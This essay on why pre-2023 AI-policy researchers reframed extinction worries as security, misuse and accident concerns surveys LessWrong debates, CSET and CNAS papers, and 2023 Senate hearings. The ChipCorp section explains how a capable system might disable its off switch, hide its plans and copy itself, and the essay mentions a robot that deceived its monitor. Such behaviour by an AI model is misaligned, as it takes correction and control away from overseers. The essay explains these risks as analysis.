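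In a 2023 LessWrong discussion of AI pauses, one commenter thought a major reason people didn't simply call for a pause was that a good one was hard to specify. The commenter argued that forbidding companies to train larger models might achieve little, because chips and methods would keep improving and allow a sudden leap once the ban ended, and that a worthwhile pause would mean asking chipmakers such as Nvidia and TSMC to shut down most of their business.

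This is a decent reason not to demand a halt, but a weaker reason not to mention the danger. A doctor can tell a patient about a disease before anyone has found a cure. Researchers could also have asked for something modest. The council's 2016 report had recommended investing in research on longer-term AI and its challenges, and a researcher could have asked Congress to fund more of it and explained why.

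### People who were less worried

Some people who seemed to be holding back were simply less worried about extinction. A commenter on one web forum, who had been in Washington for about a year and a half, estimated that people there tended to put the chance of extinction at 0.5 to 10 per cent, against 30 per cent or more among LessWrong readers. This is one person's impression, but the commenter knew 10 to 20 people in AI policy fairly well and had met perhaps 100 more.

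A person's estimate of the risk of extinction reasonably affects what they work on. Someone who puts it at 2 per cent thinks there's a 98 per cent chance that humanity will survive and have to live with whatever AI does to wars, jobs and elections, so they have strong reasons to care about policies that make those futures go better. If they spend most of a briefing on cyberattacks and China, they're telling the official what they think. Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent will find many of the same policies irrelevant.

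A low estimate doesn't explain complete silence, though. A 2 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is 160 million expected deaths. A researcher who believed that figure and was briefing officials on AI's dangers should have thought the risk worth a few minutes of the briefing.

### The charge of lying

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of dishonesty in a 2023 post called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Their main target was people who privately wanted a halt to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across the board, but who publicly promoted "responsible scaling policies". Under these, companies go on building more powerful models and promise stronger safeguards, or a pause, if certain dangers appear. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

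1. Many people in AI safety believe that a saner world would already have stopped, and that carrying on brings a chance of more than 10 per cent that everyone dies.
2. They don't say this publicly, because they think it would cost them influence, and they promote measures that seem more feasible.
3. Listeners predictably conclude that these people think it is acceptable to carry on.
4. Hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads people to believe something false is lying, whatever the intention.

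If all four are true, these people are lying. Leahy and Alfour thought this was bad strategy as well as wrong. They had often heard that most of the community disagreed with them about a halt, and they blamed people who privately agreed but kept quiet. They thought anyone who feels constrained by the Overton window is helping to keep it where it is.

They were campaigners trying to win a dispute. Andrea Miotti, also of Conjecture, directed Control AI, a campaign against responsible scaling policies whose website did not at first identify who was behind it. The post also concerns the autumn of 2023, when talk of extinction had become common, and it is more about support for a halt than about extinction. But the fourth premise would apply equally to a researcher who told Congress about China in 2020 and left out the danger that worried him most.

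### Did the accused hold the belief?

Several commenters denied the first premise. Leahy and Alfour had accused Paul Christiano, who ran the research group ARC, of "the loudest silence". He replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views, and that he often said the risk would be lower if people built AI later and more slowly, though he expected this to be costly and politically difficult. His reply is persuasive because Control AI was then sending a truck around Parliament Square in London with a video of him putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent.

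Another commenter put the chance of doom at roughly 35 per cent, but thought good safety policies could bring it below 5 per cent if a regulator required them. Someone with these views is very worried but can still sincerely prefer regulation to an immediate halt. Leahy and Alfour had inferred other people's beliefs about policy from their beliefs about danger, which is risky.

One commenter said on the record that he would press a magic button to stop all progress towards AGI for 50 years, but he did not think it very important for people to announce such views. Another argued that climate scientists helped by saying publicly that the danger was real, but that the pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy did a great deal of harm. An expert might therefore have a duty to disclose a risk, but not every drastic remedy he would accept in an ideal world.

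### Is leaving something out a lie?

Eli Tyre, another participant, agreed with most of what Leahy and Alfour wrote but disliked the word "lying". While evaluating grants, he had recently talked to a number of safety-motivated people in or near policy. His impression was that many people in AI governance say things they think are true but leave out other important things that sound extreme or strange enough to damage their credibility. His example was people who argue for rules on advanced AI because terrorists might use it to make biological weapons. He thought most of them did regard this as a real danger.

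Choosing arguments to suit the listener is ordinary advocacy, and almost everyone who has tried to persuade a legislature has done it. A campaigner against coal whose main concern is climate change may talk to a mayor about asthma because the mayor cares about local hospitals. The campaigner is not lying about asthma. The mayor can check her figures, and the case for closing the plant is as strong as those figures, whatever her motive.

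Alfour uses "lying" much more broadly than most people do. He later explained that he meant any communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks, including by omission or by accident. He also accepted that lying could sometimes be justified. A researcher could therefore have lied in his sense without doing anything wrong.

Tyre would call it a lie if a researcher who was asked directly about the risk of an AI takeover implied that the risk was lower than he privately thought. He suspected that many of the policy people he had in mind might do this, but admitted that he had no specific evidence.

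Another commenter offered Tyre a test case involving Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director. At a Senate committee hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked Matheny and other witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI. Two other witnesses played down the possibility. Matheny said he didn't know and called it a really difficult question. Tyre thought this answer was at best misleading if Matheny believed what Tyre expected him to believe, but he was unsure whether to call it a lie.

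Others objected that Peters had rambled, and had ended by asking how fast AI was advancing and when the harder problems might arrive. Matheny then discussed whether AGI was nearer or farther away than people thought, which would be a natural answer to that question. One participant who reviewed the exchange concluded that Matheny had avoided the subject without actively misleading anyone. Nobody in the discussion knew what Matheny privately believed, so his "I don't know" may have been exactly true.

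### Where the charge holds

The charge does not apply to a researcher who wrote about chip exports, believed his own argument, and left out extinction because the paper was about chips. It also does not apply to someone who thought extinction very unlikely and worked on dangers he considered more pressing. An official might have misunderstood the first researcher's motives, but mostly needed to know whether the export controls would work.

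Someone who denied worrying about existential risk when asked, or who told an official that serious people didn't believe in it, would have been dishonest. So would a researcher who presented a list of the main dangers of AI as complete but deliberately left out the one he thought worst. Even if nobody asked him a direct question, such a list implies that nothing important is missing. It would also have been dishonest to call a policy sufficient while privately thinking it hopeless. There is no documented case of a Washington researcher doing any of these things before 2023, although private briefings leave few traces.

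The motive for staying quiet also matters. A researcher who expected disbelief was protecting his own reputation, and the official lost a warning he would probably have ignored. Silence is harder to defend if the researcher feared that the official would believe him and start regulating, because he was then making a decision that elected governments are supposed to make. To its credit, Open Philanthropy published its worry about premature regulation, so any official could have read it and disagreed.

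Honest individuals can also mislead an audience together. Suppose a Senate aide hears a dozen accurate briefings on AI over three years, all of them about China, cyberattacks or unreliable software. He will reasonably conclude that experts aren't worried about AI escaping human control, though no speaker has told him anything false. One forum writer said of the years before 2023 that people had not exactly lied, but that the world had been deceived.

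A junior fellow who gave one of those briefings could have done little about this. Leahy and Alfour hold leaders and funders more responsible, because people lower down copy them. A well-known think-tank director would have risked his career far less than the fellow by telling the aide that some of his colleagues feared human extinction and others thought them mistaken.

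## How was the worry put into the language of security, competition and misuse?

Four papers published from 2018 to 2021 show how writers argued that AI was dangerous without discussing extinction. Most said openly that they had chosen a subject that excluded superintelligence, such as attacks that criminals might carry out within five years, and they rarely used euphemisms.

Writers can substitute another worry for extinction only if they were worried about extinction to begin with. Several people who wrote the papers on misuse and accidents had worked for organisations concerned with extinction, so it is at least plausible that they did this. There is no sign of such a worry behind the two papers on military power.

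### A former Navy Secretary on losing control

Richard Danzig came to AI through defence. He was a former Secretary of the Navy and a senior adviser to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published his report *Technology Roulette* in May 2018. He put "loss of control" in its subtitle, "Managing Loss of Control as Many Militaries Pursue Technological Superiority".

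Danzig accepted that the US military had good reasons to want better technology than its rivals, chiefly that superiority deters attack. But deterrence works only on people who are deciding whether to attack, so it can't prevent a malfunction. New technologies also spread quickly to other countries, which may spend less on safety. As more complicated systems interact, accidents become more likely even if the United States stays ahead. Danzig expected that the national security establishment would, a number of times, "lose control of what it creates". He thought nobody could reliably estimate the risk, and he saw no way to stop it from growing.

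He recommended that the military shift some of its planning from attacks to accidents and design systems that fail less badly and recover more easily. He also wanted the United States to work with its opponents on accident reporting, shared controls, contingency plans and treaties, because a pathogen or an AI system that another country released by mistake could harm Americans too.

Danzig meant something broader by "loss of control" than an AI system that people cannot correct. His examples include computer viruses and radiation, which have no goals. The phrase appears in his subtitle and twice in his executive summary, but the summary doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or AGI. A Pentagon official could have agreed with the whole summary and still considered rogue machines science fiction. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says that policymakers still lack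 a shared understanding of the phrase.

CNAS launched his report with a panel that included a former vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and managers from the research agencies of the Pentagon and the intelligence community. Paul Scharre, who ran the think tank's technology programme, hosted the event.

The press still drew on science fiction. *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (Freedberg, 2018) opened by asking how to stop "a Terminator scenario" before it starts. Pentagon officials had promised that a human would always have the final say on lethal force. Danzig, a former Navy Secretary, told Breaking Defense that this final say would probably come too late, and that engineers had to build in safeguards from the start. "Error is as important as malevolence," he said. Freedberg took him seriously despite the film comparison, but few junior researchers could count on the same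 deference.

### Misuse, from people who studied extinction

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) had 26 authors from very different backgrounds. Eleven gave an affiliation with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Others worked at OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and CNAS, whose two contributors included Scharre. Helen Toner, later of CSET, gave her affiliation as Open Philanthropy. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", and the Future of Life Institute paid for part of the work.

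Many of these people had certainly thought about human extinction, but the terms "extinction", "AGI" and "loss of control" do not appear in the report's roughly 100 pages. By a hand count, "existential" appears nine times, always in the name of the Cambridge centre, and "superintelligence" appears once, in the title of Bostrom's 2014 book.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, argued that AI would make attacks cheaper and put them within reach of more people. In spear phishing, for example, an attacker studies one victim and writes a fraudulent message to suit them, perhaps posing as a colleague. This works better than sending the same email to a million strangers, but it takes skilled labour, so attackers reserve it for valuable targets. If AI can do the research and the writing, a criminal can tailor messages to thousands of people at once, even in a language he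 doesn't speak. The report made similar arguments about drones, surveillance and propaganda. In one of its fictional scenarios, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot. The robot joins a German ministry's own robots and, as the assassin intended, sweeps the corridors until it recognises the finance minister.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers take the harmful uses of their work seriously. It proposed that the field borrow practices from computer security, such as "red teaming", in which an organisation's own experts attack its systems to find weaknesses. It also suggested further study of ideas such as checking risky research before publication and monitoring computing hardware.

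*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* left out loss of control by limiting its scope to intentional harm and to technologies that existed or were plausible within five years. This excluded a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers, though the report called such threats "real, important, and urgent". It reported that nearly all the AI researchers in one survey expected machines eventually to outperform people at every task the survey covered, and that most thought this more likely than not within 50 years. But it placed the implications outside its main scope.

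The 2018 report returned to the long term in its conclusion and treated it as a problem of misuse. It acknowledged that others had written a great deal about accidents with highly capable systems, then warned that such systems might have a "just add your own goals" property, so that a hacker could give them dangerous goals. A margin note cited page 107 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which sets out the thesis that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Bostrom used the thesis to argue that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily care about people, whereas the report used it to support a warning about whoever sets the machine's goals.

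The authors also wrote that the "robot apocalypse" trope and the opposite "automation boon" trope, which treats automation as a blessing, both had obvious shortcomings. They asked whether "dual-use", meaning technology that serves both good and bad ends, might be a more productive narrative. This published discussion is the closest thing in the four papers to a deliberate decision about framing.

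The executive summary, the part a busy official was most likely to read, omits the acknowledgements about races and long-term AI, though it would be unfair to call any of this concealment.

### Accidents at CSET

CSET probably came closest to discussing loss of control in a July 2021 policy brief, *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), which warned that companies, governments and militaries were about to put fragile systems in charge of power plants, hospitals and weapons. Toner was by then CSET's director of strategy, and Zachary Arnold was a research fellow there. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists Toner as a board member.

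They borrowed their main framework from the safety team at DeepMind, and it sorts failures into three types:

- Robustness: unfamiliar inputs make a system malfunction. In one of their stories, a missile-defence system mistakes an odd glare over the Bering Strait for a volley of missiles and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders think they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike.
- Specification: a system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted. A program that runs power stations for profit ignores wear on the turbines, drives them too hard during a heat wave and blacks out the grid.
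- Assurance: people can't adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. Ambulance dispatchers watch software send patients from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens, and do nothing because its strange decisions have always turned out well before.

Their recommendations were modest. They wanted government to collect reports of accidents and near misses, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aviation, and to spend more on safety research. They also wanted Congress to fund a national platform where anyone could test an AI system. They thought the United States might even be able to work on accidents with China, which faced the same risks.

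The brief does not use the words "extinction", "existential", "superintelligence" or "AGI", or the phrase "loss of control". It uses "catastrophic" once, about AI in complex machinery. But near the end of the part on assurance, Arnold and Toner write that an AI system "might even actively resist being controlled", either by design or as a strategy learned in training.

A learned strategy of resisting control is almost exactly what Bostrom feared, but Arnold and Toner offer no example of a system that learned to resist. In the story that follows, faulty wiring confuses an airliner's autopilot, and a stabilising feature that engineers deliberately built in weakens the pilots' attempts to recover. The plane hits a hotel and kills hundreds of people.

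They may have lacked a realistic one. They wrote only about technology that already existed or soon would, and drew most of their stories from real incidents, such as the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. That was a sensible way to persuade a sceptical reader in 2021. It also suited the magazine *National Defense*, with which Toner discussed the brief (CSET, *Algorithmic Warfare*).

### Competition between states

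A typical paper on competition leaves even less room for existential risk. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, published in the Texas National Security Review in May 2018, examines how AI might change military power and international politics. It focuses on "advanced, narrow applications", or systems that do one kind of task well, and compares AI to the combustion engine and electricity rather than to any particular weapon.

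Comparing AI to engines or electricity is useful for a defence planner, because armies that reorganised themselves around engines did better than those that merely bought some. But engines and electricity have no aims, so the comparison leads people to ask who will adopt AI first and who will use it best, and gives them little reason to ask whether it will obey. Arnold and Toner also compared AI to electricity, but to show how long AI might take to spread and how dependent on it people might become.

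CSET's early work on chip-making equipment is a more likely case of substitution than the 2018 article, which did not come from CSET and contains nothing to suggest a hidden fear of extinction. A researcher who feared loss of control could have wanted to restrict sales of those machines so that fewer groups could build dangerous systems. Officials were instead persuaded by the argument that restrictions would hold back China.

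### One failure, described in two ways

Arnold and Toner describe an invented company, ChipCorp, whose new software runs its computer-chip factory. Managers tell the software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line that quarter. The software overheats the factory's six lithography machines, each worth over $100 million. With no chips to package, the line never starts, so it never has an unplanned outage. The company goes bankrupt.

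Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has given a mathematical explanation of this kind of failure. If a system can adjust *n* quantities but its goal depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values when doing so helps achieve the goal at all. The managers cared about the lithography machines but had not put them into the goal, so the goal included no penalty for destroying them.

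So far Russell and Bostrom would agree with CSET. Now suppose that the software is much more capable and can predict that its managers may switch it off. It will score *V* if it runs all quarter and nothing if they stop it, which it estimates has probability *p*. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is (1 − *p*)*V*. If disabling the switch takes *c* points off its score, its expected score is *V* − *c*. Disabling the switch is therefore better whenever *c* is less than *pV*. With a score of 100 at stake and a 10 per cent chance of being stopped, the software should accept a loss of up to 10 points to prevent it.

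The software resists being shut down, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, because it cannot prevent outages while it is off. It has similar reason to hide its plans, copy itself to other computers and acquire money, since each would help with almost any goal. If it can outwit everyone who tries to stop it, people may never get control back.

The table compares this version with the one that CSET would give to an official.

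| | As Bostrom or Russell would tell it | As Arnold and Toner would tell it |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake | The goal leaves out most of what people care about | The goal leaves out the lithography machines |
| Why nobody stops it | The system expects interference and prevents it | The system acts too fast, or its operators trust it too much |
| The damage | Worldwide and permanent, possibly extinction | Six wrecked machines and a bankrupt company |
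| What happens next | Nobody gets a second try | Investigators find the cause and other factories learn from it |
| What government should do | Stop anyone from building such a system until it reliably accepts correction | Fund safety research, set up testing and collect accident reports |

The language of security, competition and misuse still conveys much of the original worry. An official who reads the factory story learns that a machine can follow its instructions perfectly and still ruin its owner, which is the hardest part of the argument for many people. Testing and safety research would help with both versions of the worry. Incident reports could too, if they recorded small cases of systems deceiving their operators. Arnold and Toner mention a laboratory case in which a robot learned to trick its human monitor into thinking it was doing its task.

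But the official does not learn that a capable system might have a reason to seek power, or that the harm might be irreversible. Accident reporting works only if people survive the accident and can change the design. Aviation became safe because people investigated many crashes. If people might not recover from the first serious failure of an AI system, regulators have to act before it happens.

The difference in scale is less clear. The missile-defence story ends with a Chinese order to retaliate, and a reader can easily imagine a nuclear war following. But that war would start because people misread a malfunction, not because the machine was pursuing a goal of its own.

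A quotation in Arnold and Toner's brief is a small example of this change in language. They write that "one prominent researcher" has compared AI to the genie in the lamp, who gives you what you ask for instead of what you want. An endnote identifies him as Russell and cites his short essay for the website Edge. In that essay, Russell also warned that a capable system would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, and that it could have an irreversible impact on humanity. The brief leaves out this warning, though readers could find it by following the endnote.

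### What an official could conclude from each argument

Arguments about misuse assume a bad actor, so the natural remedy is to keep powerful systems away from bad actors. Brundage and colleagues suggested that companies might let customers use a system over the internet without giving them a copy, and might design chips that prevent anyone from copying a trained model unless the original is deleted. Some of these measures would also help against loss of control, since it is harder for a system to escape if it cannot be copied. But a respectable company with good security and good intentions would pass every check, and Bostrom's worry applies to that company as much as to a terrorist group.

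Worries about hackers and about loss of control can call for different engineering. Brundage and colleagues proposed research into proving that a system's goals will stay the same when an adversary tries to change them, which is a sound defence against hackers. Someone worried about loss of control fears nearly the opposite, that the goals will stay the same when the system's own operators try to change them. A safe system would have to block changes from outsiders while still accepting them from its operators, and engineers who had heard only about hackers might work only on blocking outsiders.

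Arguments from competition mostly favour speed. If the danger is that China will get a technology first, the obvious answer is to get it sooner, and safety testing looks like a delay. The argument can support restrictions, but usually on the rival. It barely covers the risk that an American company could lose control of its own system.

People can combine arguments about existential risk and competition if they say what the danger is. The Center for AI Safety later promoted a strategy under which states would threaten to sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, much as nuclear powers deter one another. It paired this with investment in American chip-making to keep the country competitive. One reason for the threat is that a state rushing for superiority might lose control of its system and endanger everyone. Without that reason, the threat would serve only to stop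 a rival from winning.

The accident argument is closest to the original worry, because neither requires anyone to intend harm. But "accident" suggests a machine that has broken. Bostrom's imagined system works extremely well at the wrong task, and making it more reliable in the ordinary sense could make it more dangerous. The word also suggests that engineers will find the fault and fix it next time.

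Even so, an official who accepted the accident argument in 2021 was well placed to understand loss of control later. He already believed that machines could pursue the wrong goal and that operators might fail to stop them. He still had to accept that future systems would be far more capable and might deliberately resist being stopped. An official who had learned only that America must beat China would have had to give up part of that view.

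### Did these arguments feed the race?

Researchers who emphasized Chinese competition risked encouraging the careless race that some of them feared. Brundage and colleagues cite a simple model of such a race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by skimping on safety. The model predicts more danger when there are more teams. It also predicts more danger when the teams are more hostile to one another, because a team that dreads its rival's victory will accept a greater chance of disaster to prevent it. A researcher who persuades officials to dread a Chinese victory increases that hostility, whatever his motives.

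He may also be describing a race that has hardly begun. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) concluded that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race, despite the urgent language of many national leaders.

Defenders of the indirect approach can reply that much of the security writing warned about the dangers of competition. Danzig mainly wanted to tell the military that winning would not make it safe. Scharre, who hosted the launch of Danzig's report, warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that automated weapons might cause a "flash war", much as trading algorithms cause sudden market crashes, but without the circuit breakers that let regulators halt trading. He later wrote the Foreign Affairs article about the dangers of a perceived race. Arnold and Toner listed competitive pressure first among the things that make accidents more likely, and cited the 737 MAX, which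 Boeing had hurried through development to keep up with Airbus.

This is a good defence of those writers, but not of everyone who used the language of security. The objection is much stronger against a paper that told officials to stay ahead of China and said nothing about safety. Danzig also could not make his readers take all of his advice. In an endnote, Arnold and Toner quote Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors adopted "Terminators" that made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. An official with that question in mind could have agreed with Danzig about accidents, dismissed his treaties as unrealistic, and ordered faster machines.

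## What made open talk of extinction possible in spring 2023?

On 8 March 2023, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Senate's homeland security committee held a hearing on the risks of AI. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that Gary Peters, the chairman, opened with his worries about algorithms that nobody can explain, biased decisions on home loans and college admissions, deepfakes, China's ambition to lead the field, and the effect on jobs. Ron Johnson, a Republican, then read a statement by the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who believed that AI systems as intelligent as people already existed and feared that they would help governments build a tyranny. Neither senator mentioned extinction in his opening remarks.

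Jason Matheny, who by then ran the RAND Corporation, was one of the three witnesses, so this was probably the hearing at which Peters asked him about apocalyptic risks. If so, a senator could already raise the subject, but Matheny hadn't included it in his prepared remarks. Twelve weeks later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public warning about extinction.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter

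OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Officials who had never seen the kind of powerful AI that researchers described to them could now try it at their desks. In May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley said that Congress could not have held a hearing like that day's a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

But although ChatGPT gave the researchers an audience, it didn't change what they could comfortably say. At the March hearing, more than three months after ChatGPT's release, Peters still opened with bias, China and jobs. The timing was also awkward for effective altruists because FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of their biggest donors, had gone bankrupt earlier in the month ChatGPT came out. If the warning about extinction had come only from effective altruists, officials would have had a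 new reason to ignore it.

GPT-4 followed on 14 March. It was clearly more capable than the first version of ChatGPT, released less than four months earlier. In 2016 the White House had said that such machines were decades from matching people, an assurance that was now much harder to repeat with confidence.

In an open letter published on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It also asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, so loss of control was in the newspapers two months before the Center for AI Safety's statement. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, including Elon Musk, but few came from the leading AI companies. According to Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn*, leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google declined to sign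 and rejected the pause, so a congressional staffer who asked those companies about the letter would have heard that they disagreed with it.

### Laughter at the White House

A week later Time published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought a six-month pause was far too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under the conditions of the time, and he wanted governments to shut the work down worldwide.

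At a White House briefing, a reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether it was crazy to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die". She "couldn't suppress her laughter", according to *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), a comment piece for New Scientist by David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Cambridge. Krueger thought that, unfortunately, the worry was not crazy.

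Safety-motivated researchers had feared this reaction for years, and it came from the president's spokeswoman on camera. Anyone who had kept quiet about extinction to avoid looking foolish could fairly have felt vindicated. But she was responding to an unusually stark claim by a man with no official standing and no senior post in science, and she may have laughed partly out of surprise. Her laughter doesn't show how she would have reacted to the same worry from a famous scientist.

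### Hinton leaves Google

In early May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak more freely about the potential harms of AI. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT.

Eminent people had warned about AI before. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on the subject, had been doing so since 2013, and Stephen Hawking joined him in 2014. But Hawking was a physicist, and many researchers on neural networks thought of Russell as belonging to an older school of AI. They couldn't say that about Hinton, who had helped invent their methods and had good reason to be proud of them.

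Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. After that, a professor who wanted to reassure a worried staffer would at least have had to explain why Hinton was wrong. Hinton's reason for leaving also suggests that reticence about these dangers was not limited to Washington.

### Altman's worst fear

On 16 May a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, along with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, began by playing an AI imitation of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He said such advances were "no longer fantasies of science fiction".

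According to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Blumenthal raised extinction by reading out a sentence in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal described as his own biggest nightmare. He asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether Altman shared his concern about jobs.

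Altman had published the sentence on his blog in 2015, and it was plainly not about unemployment, but he did not correct the senator. He replied that the effect on jobs was hard to predict, that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", and that it would eliminate some jobs and create better ones. Montgomery also talked about jobs. Marcus did too, but ended by saying that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is."

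Blumenthal let Altman respond, and Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", that this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong". These statements could refer to extinction or to much less severe harm.

Blumenthal had more or less asked about jobs, so it would be unfair to call Altman's first answer a simple evasion. But when Marcus gave him a second chance, Altman still didn't say what the sentence meant. He had little reason to fear that the senators would think him a crank, since they had invited him as an expert and the chairman had just read his most alarming remark into the record in all seriousness. He may have worried about frightening them into harsher rules, or his views may have changed since 2015. If even Altman preferred a vague phrase, it's easy to see why a junior fellow would have too.

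Later in the hearing, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, deliberately or not, to kill everyone, and to say what they would do about it. Altman proposed independent audits, a federal agency to license the most capable systems, and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. He told the Senate about a central part of loss of control, but presented it as an item in a safety inspection.

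Accounts of the day mentioned little of this. CNN (2023) presented Altman's reply to Blumenthal as a comment on jobs. Akin Gump's *Congressional AI Hearing Summaries* (2023), a law firm's memo from the same day, listed the committee's concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, consumer privacy, and economic and job security.

### Twenty-two words

Two weeks after the hearing, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." In a short preface, the organisation explained that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it hoped to overcome this obstacle.

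Several people helped produce the statement. Krueger later told a committee of the Canadian parliament that he had "initiated" it. Akash helped to draft it before he left for Washington. He was feeling gloomy at the time and reacted to the idea with "meh", because the Future of Life Institute had already published an open letter and he didn't see what another would do. He describes the statement as one of about 20 projects, and says he had only a fuzzy idea of how it would help. In hindsight he thinks his contribution to one good sentence did more than 100 times as much as many of his other efforts. He had an interest in the statement's success, but his admission that nobody planned it as a masterstroke is believable because it does him no particular credit.

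Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that the statement was so short because he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the particular dangers or the remedies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message.

Each extra claim in an open letter gives somebody a reason not to sign. If a letter makes ten claims, and each would independently put off one potential signatory in five, only about 11 per cent (0.8 to the power of ten) would sign it, compared with 80 per cent for a letter making just one of the claims. Real objections overlap, so the loss would be smaller. The pause letter had run into this problem, because an executive who feared extinction could not sign it without agreeing to stop work for six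 months. The May statement did not commit its signatories to any action.

The one-sentence statement doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction, so people who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pathogen could sign as readily as people who feared that machines would escape control. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed but was more worried about computers that act directly on the physical world, where an attacker who finds one flaw may be able to exploit it in every similar machine. Two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023), he told himself to "learn not to sign on to group statements". The long list of signatures therefore showed that many experts took the risk of extinction seriously, but not that they agreed about loss of control.

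### The signatories

More than 350 people signed at the outset, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* counted 38 signatories from Google DeepMind. Microsoft had rejected the pause, but its chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed too.

The scientists mattered at least as much, because they had less to gain commercially. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, both signed. The third winner, Yann LeCun of Meta, had not signed when the statement came out. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) said the signatories also included people who had written the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, and professors from Chinese universities. It acknowledged that no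 leaders of Meta had signed. The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

Relatively few signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* worked in Washington policy. The published list includes Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and Christine Parthemore, who runs the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank. A longer copy of the statement also includes Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A Pentagon official or a Senate aide might meet any of them through work. But anyone who wanted to cite the statement in a briefing would normally have started with Hinton or Altman.

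### Why pandemics and nuclear war?

The comparisons to pandemics and nuclear weapons probably made the sentence easier for officials to accept. Governments already have agencies, budgets and treaties for both, so officials could see what treating AI as the same sort of problem would involve. They could ask who was in charge of it and how much they were spending, without first settling a philosophical argument about machine minds. Congress had already listed the two together in its December 2022 law, and the signatories were in effect asking officials to add AI to the list by name.

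In the press release, Hendrycks compared the risks of AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war. Pandemics had not been "on the public's radar" before COVID-19, he said, so it wasn't too early to set up institutions for AI. He also said the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risks of nuclear war. That cooperation gave officials a model, and it fit a proposal Altman and two colleagues had published the week before for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

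Sceptics could easily reply that pandemics have killed millions of people and nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, while the danger from advanced AI was still a forecast. The sentence also did not explain how AI could kill people, whereas readers already understood how a virus or a warhead could.

### How a strange worry became respectable

Hendrycks told the New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders, who had expressed their concerns only in private. He thought even people working on AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". He also told reporters that the centre had needed to get academics to "come out of the closet".

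This can't be true of every signatory, since Altman's blog post had been public for eight years. But Krueger, who studied under Bengio, similarly told the Canadian committee that extinction had been a taboo subject among scientists for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Both men were promoting the cause, and neither was describing Washington think tanks. Their accounts are still relevant to Washington, because officials who wanted to know whether to take the danger seriously would have asked scientists and companies.

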